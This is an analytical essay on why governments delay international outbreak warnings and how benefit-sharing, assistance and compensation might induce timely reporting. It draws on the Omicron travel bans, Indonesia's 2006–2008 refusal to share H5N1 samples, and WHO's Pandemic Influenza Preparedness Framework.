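# Benefit-sharing and assistance as inducements for timely international warning

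## Why states hold back warnings, and what a reward must outweigh

A government that detects a new disease, a reactor accident or a dangerous failure of an AI system often knows about it before anyone abroad does. Other states can prepare only if that government warns them, but doing so can hurt its trade, tourism and reputation. One response is to offer an inducement, which is anything of value that a state or person receives for giving an early warning or for sharing the samples and data behind it. Public health has the longest experience with inducements, such as vaccines, cash, emergency money and expert teams. Nuclear and military accidents provide other cases, and AI emergencies raise the same problem in a newer field.

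South Africa's report of the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021 illustrates what a country can lose by giving a warning. *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa* (Viana, Moyo and colleagues, 2022) describes the days before the report. Laboratories in Gauteng, the province around Johannesburg and Pretoria, noticed that a common diagnostic test kept missing one of the virus's genes, so they prioritised those samples for sequencing. On 19 November they found that eight of the samples belonged to a new lineage. Scientists in Botswana had meanwhile found the same unusual set of mutations in four samples, and on 23 November they uploaded the genomes to GISAID, an international database. According to the World Health Organization's *Classification of Omicron (B.1.1.529)* (2021), South Africa reported the variant to the World Health Organization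 (WHO) on 24 November, and WHO classed it as a variant of concern two days later.

Travel bans followed almost at once. Vermooten (2023), in *Impact of Omicron COVID-19 restrictions on air transport and tourism*, counts 43 states with bans at first, 90 by 13 December 2021 and 78 that still had them on 5 January 2022. In early December airlines refunded more tickets to South Africa than they sold. Health Policy Watch's *Omicron Travel Bans Violate International Health Rules* reported a survey of over 600 South African tourism businesses that found more than $63 million in cancelled bookings within about a week. The survey came from trade associations with a strong interest in getting the bans lifted, so the figure deserves some caution, but bookings clearly fell. Very few came back after Britain lifted its ban on 15 December, suppliers told Travel News. The South African foreign ministry,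 in DIRCO's *South Africa’s response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (2021), called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing".

WHO praised South Africa and Botswana for their speed and openness, and warned that blanket travel bans would not stop the spread and might discourage other states from sharing data. By 16 December laboratories had found Omicron in 87 countries, which suggests WHO was right about the spread. But the governments that closed their borders had some reason to do so. Canada stopped flights from India for five months in 2021, while the earlier Delta variant was spreading. *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions* puts the number of separate Delta introductions during the ban at 206, compared with an estimated 1,109 without it, although the benefit shrank as Delta spread elsewhere.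 A ban can be sensible for the country that imposes it even if it makes the next warning less likely, so appeals for restraint do little to protect the state that reports first.

### The duty to notify

The International Health Regulations (IHR), a set of legally binding WHO rules, require states to give such warnings. The amended text, which appears in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), has applied to most states since September 2025. National authorities must be able to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours. If the event may amount to a "public health emergency of international concern", the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. The term means an extraordinary event that threatens other states through the spread of disease and may call for a coordinated response.

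States must always report a case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. For other events, officials ask whether the public health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the state must report the event. Because of the last question, the duty to report is firmer when other countries are more likely to restrict travel or trade, which is also when reporting would harm the state most.

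The International Health Regulations (IHR) provide little leverage to make governments report on time. They set no penalty for missing the deadlines. States in dispute must first try to settle the matter by negotiation or other peaceful means, and arbitration binds only those that have accepted it. The 2024 amendments created a committee to promote implementation, but it must work in a "non-adversarial, non-punitive" manner. A timely report earns no payment either. The same amendments set up a Coordinating Financial Mechanism to find money for standing capacities such as surveillance and laboratories, but a country's claim to that support does not depend on whether it has reported anything.

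States that report outbreaks also have little protection against retaliation. A state that goes beyond WHO's recommendations and seriously disrupts travel must inform WHO within 48 hours and give its scientific reasons, and WHO may then ask it to reconsider. Health Policy Watch reported that at the start of December 2021 Botswana's ambassador in Geneva, Athaliah Molokomme, complained on behalf of 47 African states that the countries then restricting travel had not followed even this procedure. The number of bans kept rising. The IHR do protect a reporting state in one way, because WHO generally doesn't share its notification with other governments until, for example, WHO declares an emergency or confirms international spread. This didn't help South Africa, because the genomes were already in a shared database.

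### What a state can withhold, and what others can offer

"Reporting" covers several separate acts, and a state can do one without the others. It can give a warning, share data such as case numbers and genome sequences, send physical samples, or let foreign helpers in. During the SARS outbreak, China did some of these well before others. In *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, Malani and Laxminarayan (2007) recount that Guangdong province told the health ministry in Beijing about a cluster of unusual pneumonia in November 2002. China informed WHO only in early February 2003, and it kept WHO teams out of Guangdong until early April. Chinese scientists had evidence of a new coronavirus in February, but WHO's scientists could not establish its link to the disease themselves until mid-April.

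A state's legal duties differ for each act. The IHR oblige it to give the warning and to keep supplying data. Granting access is voluntary, so a state may decline WHO's offer to collaborate, although WHO should then share what it knows with other states if the risk is grave enough. Whether a state must share samples is disputed. The IHR require "public health information" but, as *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) points out, never expressly require biological samples. This gap mattered when Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu viruses in late 2006.

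Inducements also come in four kinds. Benefit-sharing gives the state part of what others make from its material or data, such as a vaccine developed from a virus it supplied. Assistance is help with the emergency itself, such as doctors, equipment or a rescue team. A cash reward is a payment for the report. Compensation covers some of the losses that the report causes. Benefit-sharing suits samples better than warnings, because a manufacturer can turn a virus into a product, while a warning alone is valuable for a few days and nobody can sell it. Assistance appeals mainly to a state that cannot cope alone. Compensation directly addresses the losses that keep states silent, but somebody has to measure them and agree to pay.

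### How large the reward must be

A simple rule gives the size of the inducement. C is the state's loss from reporting, in trade, tourism and so on. q is the chance that others find out anyway, and P is the extra penalty for having concealed the event. R is the reward for reporting, which can be cash, shared benefits or compensation. A is the value of help that goes only to states that report, so aid that would arrive even after concealment does not count towards it.

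A state that reports loses C and collects R and A, so its net loss is C − R − A. A state that stays silent loses nothing if the secret holds. If the secret comes out, it suffers the same loss C and the penalty P on top, so silence costs it q(C + P) on average. Reporting is the better choice when the first figure is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

R + A > (1 − q)C − qP

Suppose that C is $1 billion, which is a plausible order of magnitude. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours banned its food products, and Malani and Laxminarayan put the lost food sales and tourism at $790 million, far more than the epidemic cost Peru in health and productivity. Suppose also that q is 0.6 and P is $200 million. Silence then costs 0.6 × $1.2 billion, or $720 million, while reporting costs $1 billion, so the inducement has to cover the difference of $280 million. If q rises to 0.8,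 silence costs $960 million and an inducement of $40 million is enough. At a q of about 0.83, the required inducement falls to zero, and a state that considers only money will report without one.

The reward need not match the loss. In the first example, a fund that promised to cover a little over 28 percent of the loss would make warning worthwhile, because a state that stays silent already runs a large risk of bearing the loss in full. Funders can also lower the threshold instead of offering a larger reward. In the same example, each extra percentage point of q lowers it by $12 million, so satellites, independent laboratories or protection for whistleblowers may be a better way to spend the money. If other states could credibly promise to halve their restrictions, the threshold would fall from $280 million to $80 million.

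The bans imposed over Omicron show that C was large, but not that South Africa would have gained by staying silent. Botswana had found the variant independently, and so had Hong Kong, in a traveller from South Africa. With q that close to one, concealment would probably have delayed the news by only a few days. The rule assumes, however, that the loss is the same whoever reports the news and whenever they report it. A variant that reaches 87 countries in three weeks soon makes bans on any one region look pointless, so a government might hope to wait until another country had reported first and drawn the worst of the reaction.

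### What economists have found

Malani and Laxminarayan worked out a more careful version of this reasoning as a game between three players: a country with an outbreak, its trading partners and WHO. The country reports if

S ≤ [p(0) − p(c)]y

where S is the loss from sanctions, p(0) is the chance that the outbreak grows into an epidemic without outside help, p(c) is the chance with medical assistance c, and y is the toll of an epidemic at home. In words, the sanctions must cost no more than the harm that foreign help prevents. This is the rule above with q, P and R at zero and A as the only inducement.

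The model includes a difficulty that the simple rule leaves out. WHO cannot use aid as a bargaining tool, because once a report arrives it will want to contain the outbreak and will give whatever aid serves that purpose. A threat to give less is therefore not credible, and the amount that best contains the disease may not be the amount that persuades a government to report it. Subsidies for surveillance do not solve this problem, since the government decides whether to report after the money is spent. An inducement meant to change that decision requires a commitment made beforehand.

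Some of their other results are counterintuitive. Sanctions that trading partners impose on mere suspicion can increase reporting, because a country already under restrictions has less to lose. Better diagnostic tests can reduce reporting, because partners react more harshly to a more reliable positive result and relax more when they hear nothing, which makes reporting less attractive relative to silence. The 2007 draft finds that more accurate rumours might also discourage reporting. The published version, *Incentives for reporting infectious disease outbreaks* (2011), treats informal surveillance as less likely to discourage disclosure. In either case, the advice to raise q needs some care, because better information can also change how harshly other states respond.

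There is some evidence that governments respond to these incentives. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examined meningitis reports from 54 African countries before and after two policy changes. After an outbreak at the 1987 Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccine that many could not afford, and a country that reported meningitis risked drawing attention to its own pilgrims. After a large epidemic in 1996, WHO formed a group that supplied subsidised vaccine to countries whose case counts crossed an epidemic threshold, so supply depended on reporting. After the Saudi requirement, an additional 5 percent of the countries stopped reporting cases each year. After the subsidy was introduced, about 6 percent more reported each year. Measles reports, used as a comparison, showed no similar change.

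The changes were sharpest outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries with a long history of epidemics. Belt countries could hardly claim to have no cases, so in the terms of the rule their q was already high. Laxminarayan and colleagues acknowledge the limits of an observational study. WHO introduced a standard reporting method along with the vaccine scheme, and this also improved reporting, though they argue that the method should have mattered most inside the belt. More important for early warning, their measure is whether a country reported any cases in a given year, so it cannot show whether the vaccine brought reports sooner.

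### What the rule leaves out

Governments do not decide as a single actor weighing financial gains and losses, as the rule assumes. Prestige can outweigh money, either for or against reporting. Some leaders would rather absorb a large loss than admit a failure, while South Africa's statement on the bans showed pride in the scientists who had found the variant. Secrecy can also outweigh money, since a truthful report of an accident at a weapons site may reveal what the site was for. No payment of a realistic size will persuade a government to disclose that.

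Officials also have personal interests. A minister or provincial health chief may lose their job over a report that would benefit the country, and a reward to the treasury does nothing for that person. In the SARS case, the news reached Beijing more than two months before it reached WHO, so the province's willingness to pass it upwards was not enough to ensure a timely international warning.

Finally, a government cannot report an outbreak it does not know about. Viana and colleagues estimate that the main Omicron lineage began to branch around 9 October 2021, more than six weeks before the report to WHO, and no reward could have produced a warning during most of that time. But governments have some control over how much they know. In Malani and Laxminarayan's model, a country considers the consequences of finding an outbreak when it decides how much to spend on surveillance, and a country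 that expects only sanctions has less reason to look for one.

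## Indonesia's refusal to share bird flu samples, 2006–2008

Around the end of 2006 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu viruses to WHO and said it would resume only when poorer countries had a secure share of the vaccines that companies made from the viruses. Inducements usually start with an offer from the countries that want the information, but here the government that held it made the first demand. The dispute lasted more than four years, until WHO's members agreed on the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework (PIP Framework) in 2011.

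### The outbreak and the flu network

The H5N1 virus circulates mainly in birds and rarely infects people, but more than half of those with confirmed infections had died. Indonesia found it in poultry in 2003 and in people in July 2005. Rourke (2020), in *Restricting Access to Pathogen Samples and Epidemiological Data*, counts 19 human cases in 2005 and 55 in 2006, while the share of patients who died rose from 63 to 80 percent. In 18 percent of cases it was unclear whether the patient had been near sick or dead poultry. The figures suggested that the virus might be growing more dangerous and starting to pass between people. Indonesian officials later gave a less alarming explanation for the deaths, citing difficult diagnosis, late treatment and a shortage of well-equipped hospitals, according to *Reports examine high H5N1 death rate in Indonesia* (2008) from CIDRAP News, a University of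 Minnesota news service. Scientists needed to examine the virus itself to judge between these explanations.

Vaccine manufacturers normally got flu viruses through the Global Influenza Surveillance Network, which WHO set up in 1952 and which became the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS) in 2011. National laboratories sent samples to collaborating centres in the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia. WHO then recommended strains for vaccines, and manufacturers received the viruses free of charge. No contract covered any of these transfers. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* (Garrett and Fidler, 2007) put yearly vaccine output at 250 to 300 million doses, most for people in rich countries. This caused little friction over seasonal flu, since many poor countries did not routinely vaccinate against it, but they would want vaccine in a pandemic.

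Under WHO's March 2005 guidance, the network's laboratories were to ask the country of origin for permission before publishing results from its viruses or passing the viruses to anyone outside the network.

### How the sharing stopped

Endang Sedyaningsih, Health Minister Siti Fadilah Supari and colleagues set out the government's side in *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008), which CIDRAP News summarises in *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008). Sedyaningsih and colleagues write that Indonesia sent all its clinical specimens to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Hong Kong University until the end of 2006. In April 2006, they say, foreign scientists began presenting analyses of viruses from these specimens at conferences without asking or telling Indonesia. Others offered Indonesians co-authorship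 only when the manuscript was nearly finished.

In May 2006 eight blood relatives fell ill, and seven of them died. Critics abroad complained that Indonesia had released the genetic data only to a small circle of researchers. The government responded by making all its H5N1 sequences public, but it also decided that its own laboratories would confirm human cases from then on. It still sent samples to the CDC for risk assessment and vaccine development.

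By then Supari had a low opinion of how wealthy countries would behave in a pandemic. In her book *It's Time for the World to Change*, quoted in Elbe's *Haggling over viruses* (2010), she recounts that in 2005 she found money to buy the antiviral Tamiflu for Indonesia's first patients, but countries without a single human case had already bought up the supply. Australia and Thailand gave her some of theirs. Late in 2006 an Australian journalist told her that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from a strain that Indonesia had given to WHO. She was "happy" to learn that this strain was more virulent than others, and so the one vaccine makers would most want, because it meant "bargaining power!" Supari later withdrew the book's English edition over what she said were translation errors, so its exact wording may not be fully reliable.

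Rourke and Elbe date the decision to stop sharing to December 2006, while the Indonesian officials date it to January 2007. The foreign press reported it in early February, along with talks between Indonesia and Baxter International, an American drug company. Fidler (2007) writes in *Indonesia's Decision to Withhold Influenza Virus Samples from the World Health Organization* that Indonesia wanted intellectual property rights over the samples and access to any vaccine that Baxter made from them. This would have been the simplest form of benefit-sharing, a private deal between one country and one manufacturer, and would have done nothing for other poor countries.

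### The talks of 2007

WHO tried to settle the matter quickly. In February 2007, by Supari's account, its officials offered her a laboratory upgrade and as much vaccine as Indonesia needed. She turned both down because she wanted Indonesia to receive vaccines as a right in return for sharing its viruses, not as charity. Whether or not it influenced her, there was also reason to doubt that WHO could deliver the vaccine, since it made none itself and in a pandemic would have had to get doses from manufacturers in countries whose own people wanted them first.

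On 16 February Indonesia and WHO issued a joint statement in which Indonesia agreed to resume sharing samples. WHO agreed to help develop fairer arrangements, possibly including material transfer agreements, which are contracts that set out what the recipient of a sample may do with it. The two sides immediately disagreed about when sharing would resume. David Heymann of WHO hoped for samples within a week or two, but Supari said Indonesia would send them only when the new arrangements were in place.

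A second agreement followed in Jakarta in late March. According to Irwin's *Indonesia, H5N1, and Global Health Diplomacy* (2010), WHO promised to help expand vaccine production, explore stockpiles and revise its laboratories' terms of reference. WHO's network then received three samples. In April WHO awarded a total of $18 million to Indonesia and five other countries to build up their own vaccine manufacturing, but the money did not end the dispute either.

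Supari took her demands to the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, which adopted resolution WHA60.28 on 23 May 2007 after last-minute negotiations. The resolution had two aims, the "timely sharing of viruses and specimens" and the "transparent, fair and equitable sharing" of the benefits. Fidler, in his 2008 article on the dispute, shows that it left much unresolved. Most of the text consists of requests to WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, including two for working groups, one to propose reforms to the sharing of viruses and one to review progress on access to vaccines. The resolution reaffirmed both states' duties under the IHR and their sovereign rights over their biological resources, so both sides could cite it. Assembly resolutions are also not legally binding.

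Talks in Singapore that summer ended without agreement. In Geneva in November, Indonesia insisted on a standard material transfer agreement for every sample that left the country. The recipient could use the virus for diagnosis but would need the country of origin's permission to make a vaccine from it or use it commercially in any other way. A statement from the meeting acknowledged a breakdown of trust in the network, and WHO agreed to build a system to track where each sample went.

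### What Indonesia held back

The halt was never total, and accounts differ on when Indonesia sent samples. After the three samples in the spring of 2007, Fidler mentions some from two fatal cases in Bali in September. According to Clinica's trade press report *Indonesia shares flu virus samples as crisis persists*, Indonesia withheld samples from August until 22 February 2008, when it sent some more. The report cites *The Guardian* for the reason: President Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono had stepped in after Supari accused the United States of misusing the viruses. By May 2008 Indonesia was again refusing to send samples.

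That month Indonesia offered to share the genetic sequences of its viruses through GISAID, then a new database. Sequences can only partly replace virus samples. They let scientists follow mutations, but Richard Holbrooke and Laurie Garrett objected in *'Sovereignty' That Risks Global Health* (2008) that without the virus nobody could check the data or make a vaccine. The claim about vaccines was already becoming less true. Edward Hammond, writing for the campaign group GRAIN, pointed out that laboratories were increasingly able to build flu viruses from published sequences. If so, a country that shared its sequences also gave up much of its bargaining position.

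Irwin reports that Indonesia sent the network no samples in 2009. Sedyaningsih replaced Supari as minister that October and kept the policy. She told reporters that sharing would depend on an international agreement on material transfer (Taipei Times, 2009).

### Reports of human cases

For the first year and a half of the dispute, Indonesia withheld mainly samples and kept reporting human cases. Until early 2008 the ministry announced deaths by e-mail and ran an information centre that confirmed cases almost around the clock. It then let both services lapse, and on 5 June 2008 Supari said that prompt announcements would end. CIDRAP News' *Indonesia quits offering prompt notice of H5N1 cases* (2008) quotes her as asking, "How does it help us to announce these deaths?" By WHO's count, Indonesia then had 133 confirmed cases and 108 deaths.

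Heymann soon interpreted this to mean that Indonesia would stop telling the public about each case but would still tell WHO, as the IHR required. Indonesia's reporting over the following months fell short of that. A teenage girl in Jakarta tested positive on 13 May and died the next day. CIDRAP News' *Indonesia confirms 2 recent avian flu deaths* (2008) reports that WHO announced on 19 June, more than five weeks after the test, that it had received official notification. The IHR deadline for notification is 24 hours. A WHO official said that the agency had known of the recent cases unofficially and that they did not change its view of the risk.

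US Embassy Jakarta's *Indonesia - June 6 Avian Influenza Update* (2008) reported that a senior official's slides showed 136 cases when WHO's website had 133. Key officials in the ministry disagreed with Supari's decision, and one planned to write to her that national law required prompt notice to the public. By the end of the year she had tightened her control. US Embassy Jakarta's *Indonesia - December 3 Avian Influenza Update* (2008) describes two new cases. The ministry reported one, a nine-year-old girl in Riau province, to WHO in confidence. The other was a 15-year-old girl in Semarang who had died. Laboratory staff told the embassy that she had tested positive, but Supari publicly denied it, and the staff told WHO that they were not authorised to discuss it. The ministry had also barred WHO staff from investigating suspected cases.

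WHO's Jakarta office didn't think that Indonesia was breaking the IHR. That view is fair for the Riau case, since a government may notify WHO in confidence, but it is hard to apply to Semarang if the laboratory result was right. The United States was a party to the wider dispute and had reason to make Supari's ministry look bad, but the cable records WHO's more lenient opinion as well as the American one.

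Public reporting then nearly stopped. In late December 2009 the ministry published the year's 20 cases, 19 of them fatal, in one short notice. The most recent case dated from September.

Supari didn't present this silence as part of the bargain over vaccines. She complained of "hurtful comments" and wanted attention for the government's achievements. Her motive was an ordinary wish to avoid embarrassment, and a guaranteed supply of vaccine would not have removed it.

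### Indonesia's argument

Indonesia's main complaint was that the countries that supplied the viruses would be the last to get pandemic vaccine and would pay the most for it. Two Indonesian diplomats in Geneva wrote in *International solidarity secures global health* (Somantri and Siahaan 2008) that Europe and North America had 90 percent of the world's production capacity for flu vaccine. They cited a WHO estimate that manufacturers could make some 400 million doses of seasonal vaccine a year, against at least 6 billion doses needed in a pandemic. Thailand's representative made a similar complaint to WHO's Executive Board in January 2007, saying that "when the pandemic occurs, they survive and we die".

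Patents worsened the dispute. WHO acknowledged that applicants had sought patents on modified versions of viruses from the network without the supplying countries' consent. Hammond, who strongly sympathises with Indonesia, found only one international application before 2006 that named H5N1 in its claims, then five in 2006 and eleven in 2007. Two of the network's collaborating centres were among the applicants. Hammond also maintains that Indonesia never sought such rights for itself, but that is hard to reconcile with the Baxter talks, or with the senior health official who told the *Financial Times* in February 2007 that the government wanted to keep the intellectual property in the virus.

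Indonesia had a stronger case when it accused WHO of breaking its own rules. The 2005 guidance, which both the Indonesian officials and Rourke quote, plainly required permission before a virus left the network. WHO later removed the guidance from its website, but the Third World Network, an advocacy group, had kept a copy.

The last part of Indonesia's argument rested on the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 environmental treaty that gives governments the authority to decide who may use genetic resources in their territory. Users must get the government's prior informed consent and agree terms with it. The treaty defines genetic material as anything of "plant, animal, microbial or other origin" that contains units of heredity, so Indonesia reasoned that a virus from an Indonesian patient was a national resource.

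This claim became known as viral sovereignty, the idea that a virus belongs to the state in whose territory someone isolates it. Rourke credits the phrase to Holbrooke and Garrett, who used it to attack Indonesia. Somantri and Siahaan adopted it in a milder sense, meaning that a country could decide whether to study a virus itself or send it abroad, track the sample, and claim a share of the benefits. They compared the vaccine makers to someone who borrows a bicycle, repaints it and sells it back to the owner at a higher price.

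### The replies

Fidler thinks the biodiversity treaty is the wrong instrument. Its drafters wanted to protect resources that countries had conserved and cultivated, such as medicinal plants, from companies that took them without payment. Indonesia had not cultivated H5N1 and wanted to get rid of it. The treaty's members had discussed bird flu only as a threat to wildlife. Rourke regards viruses as "unequivocally" within the treaty's definition, whatever its drafters had in mind, though she adds that they perhaps should not be. Her reading fits the text better. Fidler's argument is a strong reason to write a different rule for pathogens, which is roughly what governments later did for pandemic flu.

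WHO and the United States based their main legal argument against Indonesia on the International Health Regulations (IHR). Chan told the 2007 World Health Assembly that countries which withheld bird flu viruses would "fail the IHR", and the American delegation called withholding them a violation. The rules came into force only on 15 June 2007, so they could not have bound Indonesia when it stopped sharing, although a state that has accepted a treaty should not defeat its purpose before it takes effect. After that date, the legal question was whether the "public health information" covered by the rules included virus samples.

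On the wider reading, the information states must report under the IHR includes samples, because WHO cannot assess a new flu virus properly without them. The Assembly had also urged members in 2006 to send "information and relevant biological materials". But that phrase also supports the narrower reading, because it lists information and materials separately. The IHR's list of what states must report contains laboratory results and case numbers but no specimens. Negotiators had dropped a draft clause that would have required samples, and even that clause applied only to suspected deliberate releases. Fidler concluded in February 2007 that Indonesia's actions would not breach the IHR, and in 2008 he set out both readings without choosing between them. The narrower reading seems right. As Rourke observes, governments would hardly have needed to negotiate a separate agreement on flu viruses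 if the IHR had already required them to share samples.

The practical objections were stronger than the legal ones. H5N1 might change anywhere it infected people, and Indonesia, which had the most new cases, sent very few samples for most of 2007. In closing remarks that CIDRAP News quoted, Chan said of the virus-sharing resolution, "My responsibilities in implementing the IHR depend on this sharing". The policy also put Indonesians at risk, because they were the most likely to need a vaccine matched to local strains, and foreign laboratories could not keep one up to date without recent samples. Somantri and Siahaan answered that Indonesia now had a high-containment laboratory and could assess the risk at home. But a risk assessment by the government in dispute was of limited use to other countries if they could not check it, particularly when that government had also stopped announcing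 deaths.

Mike Leavitt, the US health secretary, accepted that vaccine access was a legitimate concern but opposed linking it to the sharing of samples. "World health should not be the subject of barter," he said. In April 2008 he accused Indonesia of wanting royalties. According to the Taipei Times (2008), an adviser to Supari replied that Indonesia did not want money, only a mechanism such as bulk purchasing or lower prices for poor countries.

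### What the refusal won and what it cost

Poor countries had complained about access to flu vaccine before, with little result. Within a year of the halt, WHO's members had put the subject on their formal agenda, and WHO was working on a tracking system and a possible stockpile. The United States at first rejected material transfer agreements as too burdensome, but by the end of 2007 it had accepted them under the name "standard terms and conditions", according to Hammond. Fidler concluded that the 2007 resolution had established how useful it was for a country to withhold samples. But in February 2007 Indonesia had turned down vaccine and equipment in favour of a reform that WHO's members did not agree on until 2011. If H5N1 had begun to spread between people in those years, Indonesians would have had neither the supplies nor the reform.

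Supari's position also depended on conditions that few countries could reproduce. Foreign governments feared this particular virus, Indonesia had the most worrying strain, and she had to block the other routes out of the country. In 2008 her government banned a US Navy medical laboratory that had worked in Jakarta for decades, and Elbe suggests she saw it as a back channel for samples. He also cites interviews in which some Indonesian officials said she was using the dispute to distract from failures at home. Her charge that the United States might turn the viruses into biological weapons, which Elbe calls outlandish, cannot have made agreement easier.

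The harm to surveillance is harder to measure. Indonesia had 42 human cases in 2007, bringing its total to 116, and the published accounts mention samples from only a handful of that year's cases. Scientists abroad therefore saw few of the viruses from the country where they most feared a dangerous mutation. H5N1 did not begin to spread easily between people, and the 2009 pandemic came from another flu virus, H1N1. So there is no sign that the gap caused deaths, but Indonesia could not have known this when it took the risk.

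Scholars disagree about what caused the dispute and how much it changed. Elbe blames rich countries' treatment of bird flu as a threat to national security. Poorer states saw from the rush for drugs that they would lose out, and Indonesia learned how valuable its samples were. Rourke gives more weight to existing practice. She recounts that during the SARS outbreak of 2003, WHO reportedly told scientists in Taiwan to ask Beijing for virus samples that WHO itself held, which implied that the samples were China's. In her account, Indonesia put this practice into legal language, and WHO then gave it legitimacy by accepting it.

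Kamradt-Scott and Lee (2011), in *Challenging the Status Quo*, describe a more isolated episode, in which support for Indonesia among poorer countries faded and none of them withheld samples in turn. Elbe likewise found no other formal refusal, even during the 2009 pandemic. The accounts differ partly because Rourke was writing almost a decade later and also counts delays and restrictions that no government announced as policy. The narrower finding still matters for anyone designing an inducement, because many governments shared Indonesia's grievance and could see that withholding had got results, yet none of them openly copied it in the first four years.

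## The Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework

Negotiators in Geneva settled the virus-sharing dispute on 16 April 2011, more than four years after Indonesia stopped sending its bird flu samples. Shashikant, reporting for the Third World Network, called the deal a milestone because it gave WHO its first contracts covering both the sharing of flu viruses and the resulting benefits. The World Health Assembly adopted the deal on 24 May.

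WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2011) puts viruses and benefits "on an equal footing". States should send potentially pandemic viruses to WHO's laboratory network, and companies that use the viruses or the network should give back products, licences or money. Companies are bound more tightly than states, however. The framework is an Assembly resolution, and its provisions for states are mostly worded as "should", while a company that wants the viruses must sign a contract with WHO that provides for binding arbitration.

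The framework covers H5N1 and any other flu virus that has infected people and whose haemagglutinin, a surface protein that the immune system recognises, differs from those of seasonal flu viruses. It applies to patients' specimens, viruses grown from them, genetic material extracted from the viruses, and the modified viruses that network laboratories prepare for vaccine makers. It excludes seasonal flu and all other pathogens, so it did not apply to COVID-19.

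### The two contracts

A standard contract governs transfers between laboratories in the GISRS network. A laboratory accepts this contract by accepting its WHO designation, usually without signing anything. Under the contract, the sender consents in advance to the virus going to other network laboratories, and to outsiders that have signed a contract with WHO. Indonesia had accused laboratories of ignoring the need for such consent.

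In return, the receiving laboratory must actively involve scientists from the country of origin in its research and in preparing manuscripts. Neither laboratory "should" seek intellectual property rights on the materials. If a laboratory seriously breaches the terms, WHO's Director-General can suspend or revoke its designation, the heaviest penalty available.

A separate contract governs transfers to companies, universities and anyone else outside the network. WHO signs this outside contract with each recipient. A manufacturer of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two commitments from a menu of six:

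- donate at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it is produced
- reserve at least 10 percent for WHO at affordable prices
- donate an agreed number of antiviral treatment courses
- reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms
- grant such licences free of royalties, either to those manufacturers or to WHO

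The 10 percent is a starting point for negotiation, and a footnote allows anything from 5 to 20 percent. A vaccine company could also choose two of the last four options and promise no vaccine. Makers of other products, such as diagnostic tests, must choose one commitment from a similar list, while a university only has to "consider" contributing.

The contract does not forbid a company from patenting a vaccine it develops from the virus. Indonesia had objected to such patents, so companies are asked under the framework to provide licences or products in exchange.

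### From a swab to a vaccine dose

Suppose a poultry farmer falls ill and the national influenza centre finds H5N1 in a throat swab. The IHR require the government to notify WHO, and the framework adds nothing to that duty. Under the framework, the laboratory should then send the virus to a WHO collaborating centre or a specialist H5 laboratory of its country's choice. It should do so "in a rapid, systematic and timely manner", "as feasible", but the text sets no deadline in days. The government may also make a private deal with a company, as Indonesia tried to do with Baxter, provided that the network gets the same material as a priority.

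The sender records the shipment in an electronic tracking system. The collaborating centre must then give the country a summary of its analyses, and it submits the virus's genetic sequence to databases such as GISAID. If existing vaccine strains match the new virus poorly, scientists may modify it into a candidate vaccine virus, a strain suited to mass production. Vaccine makers can request the candidate on equal terms, and laboratories in the country of origin can receive it at the same time.

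The company's obligations begin here, because it must sign the outside contract before it receives the candidate. It may then develop and test a vaccine for years without owing WHO a dose. Its vaccine commitments cover "real time pandemic vaccine production", so they take effect only when a pandemic comes. Suppose the company has agreed to donate 5 percent of its production and reserve another 5 percent, and then makes 50 million doses a month. Each month WHO would receive 2.5 million doses free and could buy another 2.5 million. WHO would distribute them according to public health risk and need, and the farmer's country would have no special claim to them because it supplied the virus.

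### The yearly contribution

Companies that make flu vaccines, drugs or tests and use the network also pay a partnership contribution every year. Together they owe half of the network's running costs, which were about $56.5 million in 2010, so their yearly total came to about $28 million. The framework provides for the total to change with the costs, but it was still $28 million in 2023, according to WHO's progress report *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2023).

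WHO's Executive Board decided in 2012 how to divide the money. Up to 10 percent pays for the secretariat that runs the framework. Of the rest, about 70 percent goes to preparedness and 30 percent into a reserve for the next flu pandemic. The preparedness budget for 2022 and 2023 was $30 million, of which WHO had spent $18.3 million by June 2023. Laboratories and surveillance had the largest share, and smaller sums went to areas such as vaccine regulation and planning how to deliver supplies. The reserve stood at $76.7 million in June 2023.

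Companies have mostly paid their contributions. By mid-2023, WHO had collected at least 97 percent of the contributions for each year from 2013 to 2021, but only 68 percent of those for 2022. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, published for the 2026 anniversary, reports a total of $350 million collected and 86 countries supported.

### What the contracts have secured

By the same anniversary count, WHO has signed more than 100 outside contracts and secured about 11 percent of future pandemic vaccine production. WHO's *Six years after COVID-19’s global alarm* (2026) reports only 19 contracts with makers of pandemic products, eight of them signed in 2025, so the great majority of the outside contracts must be with universities and research institutes, which owe little or nothing. The 19 contracts cover more than 900 million vaccine doses, along with antivirals, diagnostics and syringes.

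In mid-2023 the corresponding figures were about 10 percent of production and more than 420 million doses. The number of doses has more than doubled since then, while the share has barely changed. Most of the increase seems to come from a higher estimate of how much the world's factories could produce, which rose from roughly 4 billion doses to 8 billion. If production fell short of that estimate, WHO would receive fewer doses. Some of the doses are only reserved, and somebody would have to pay for them.

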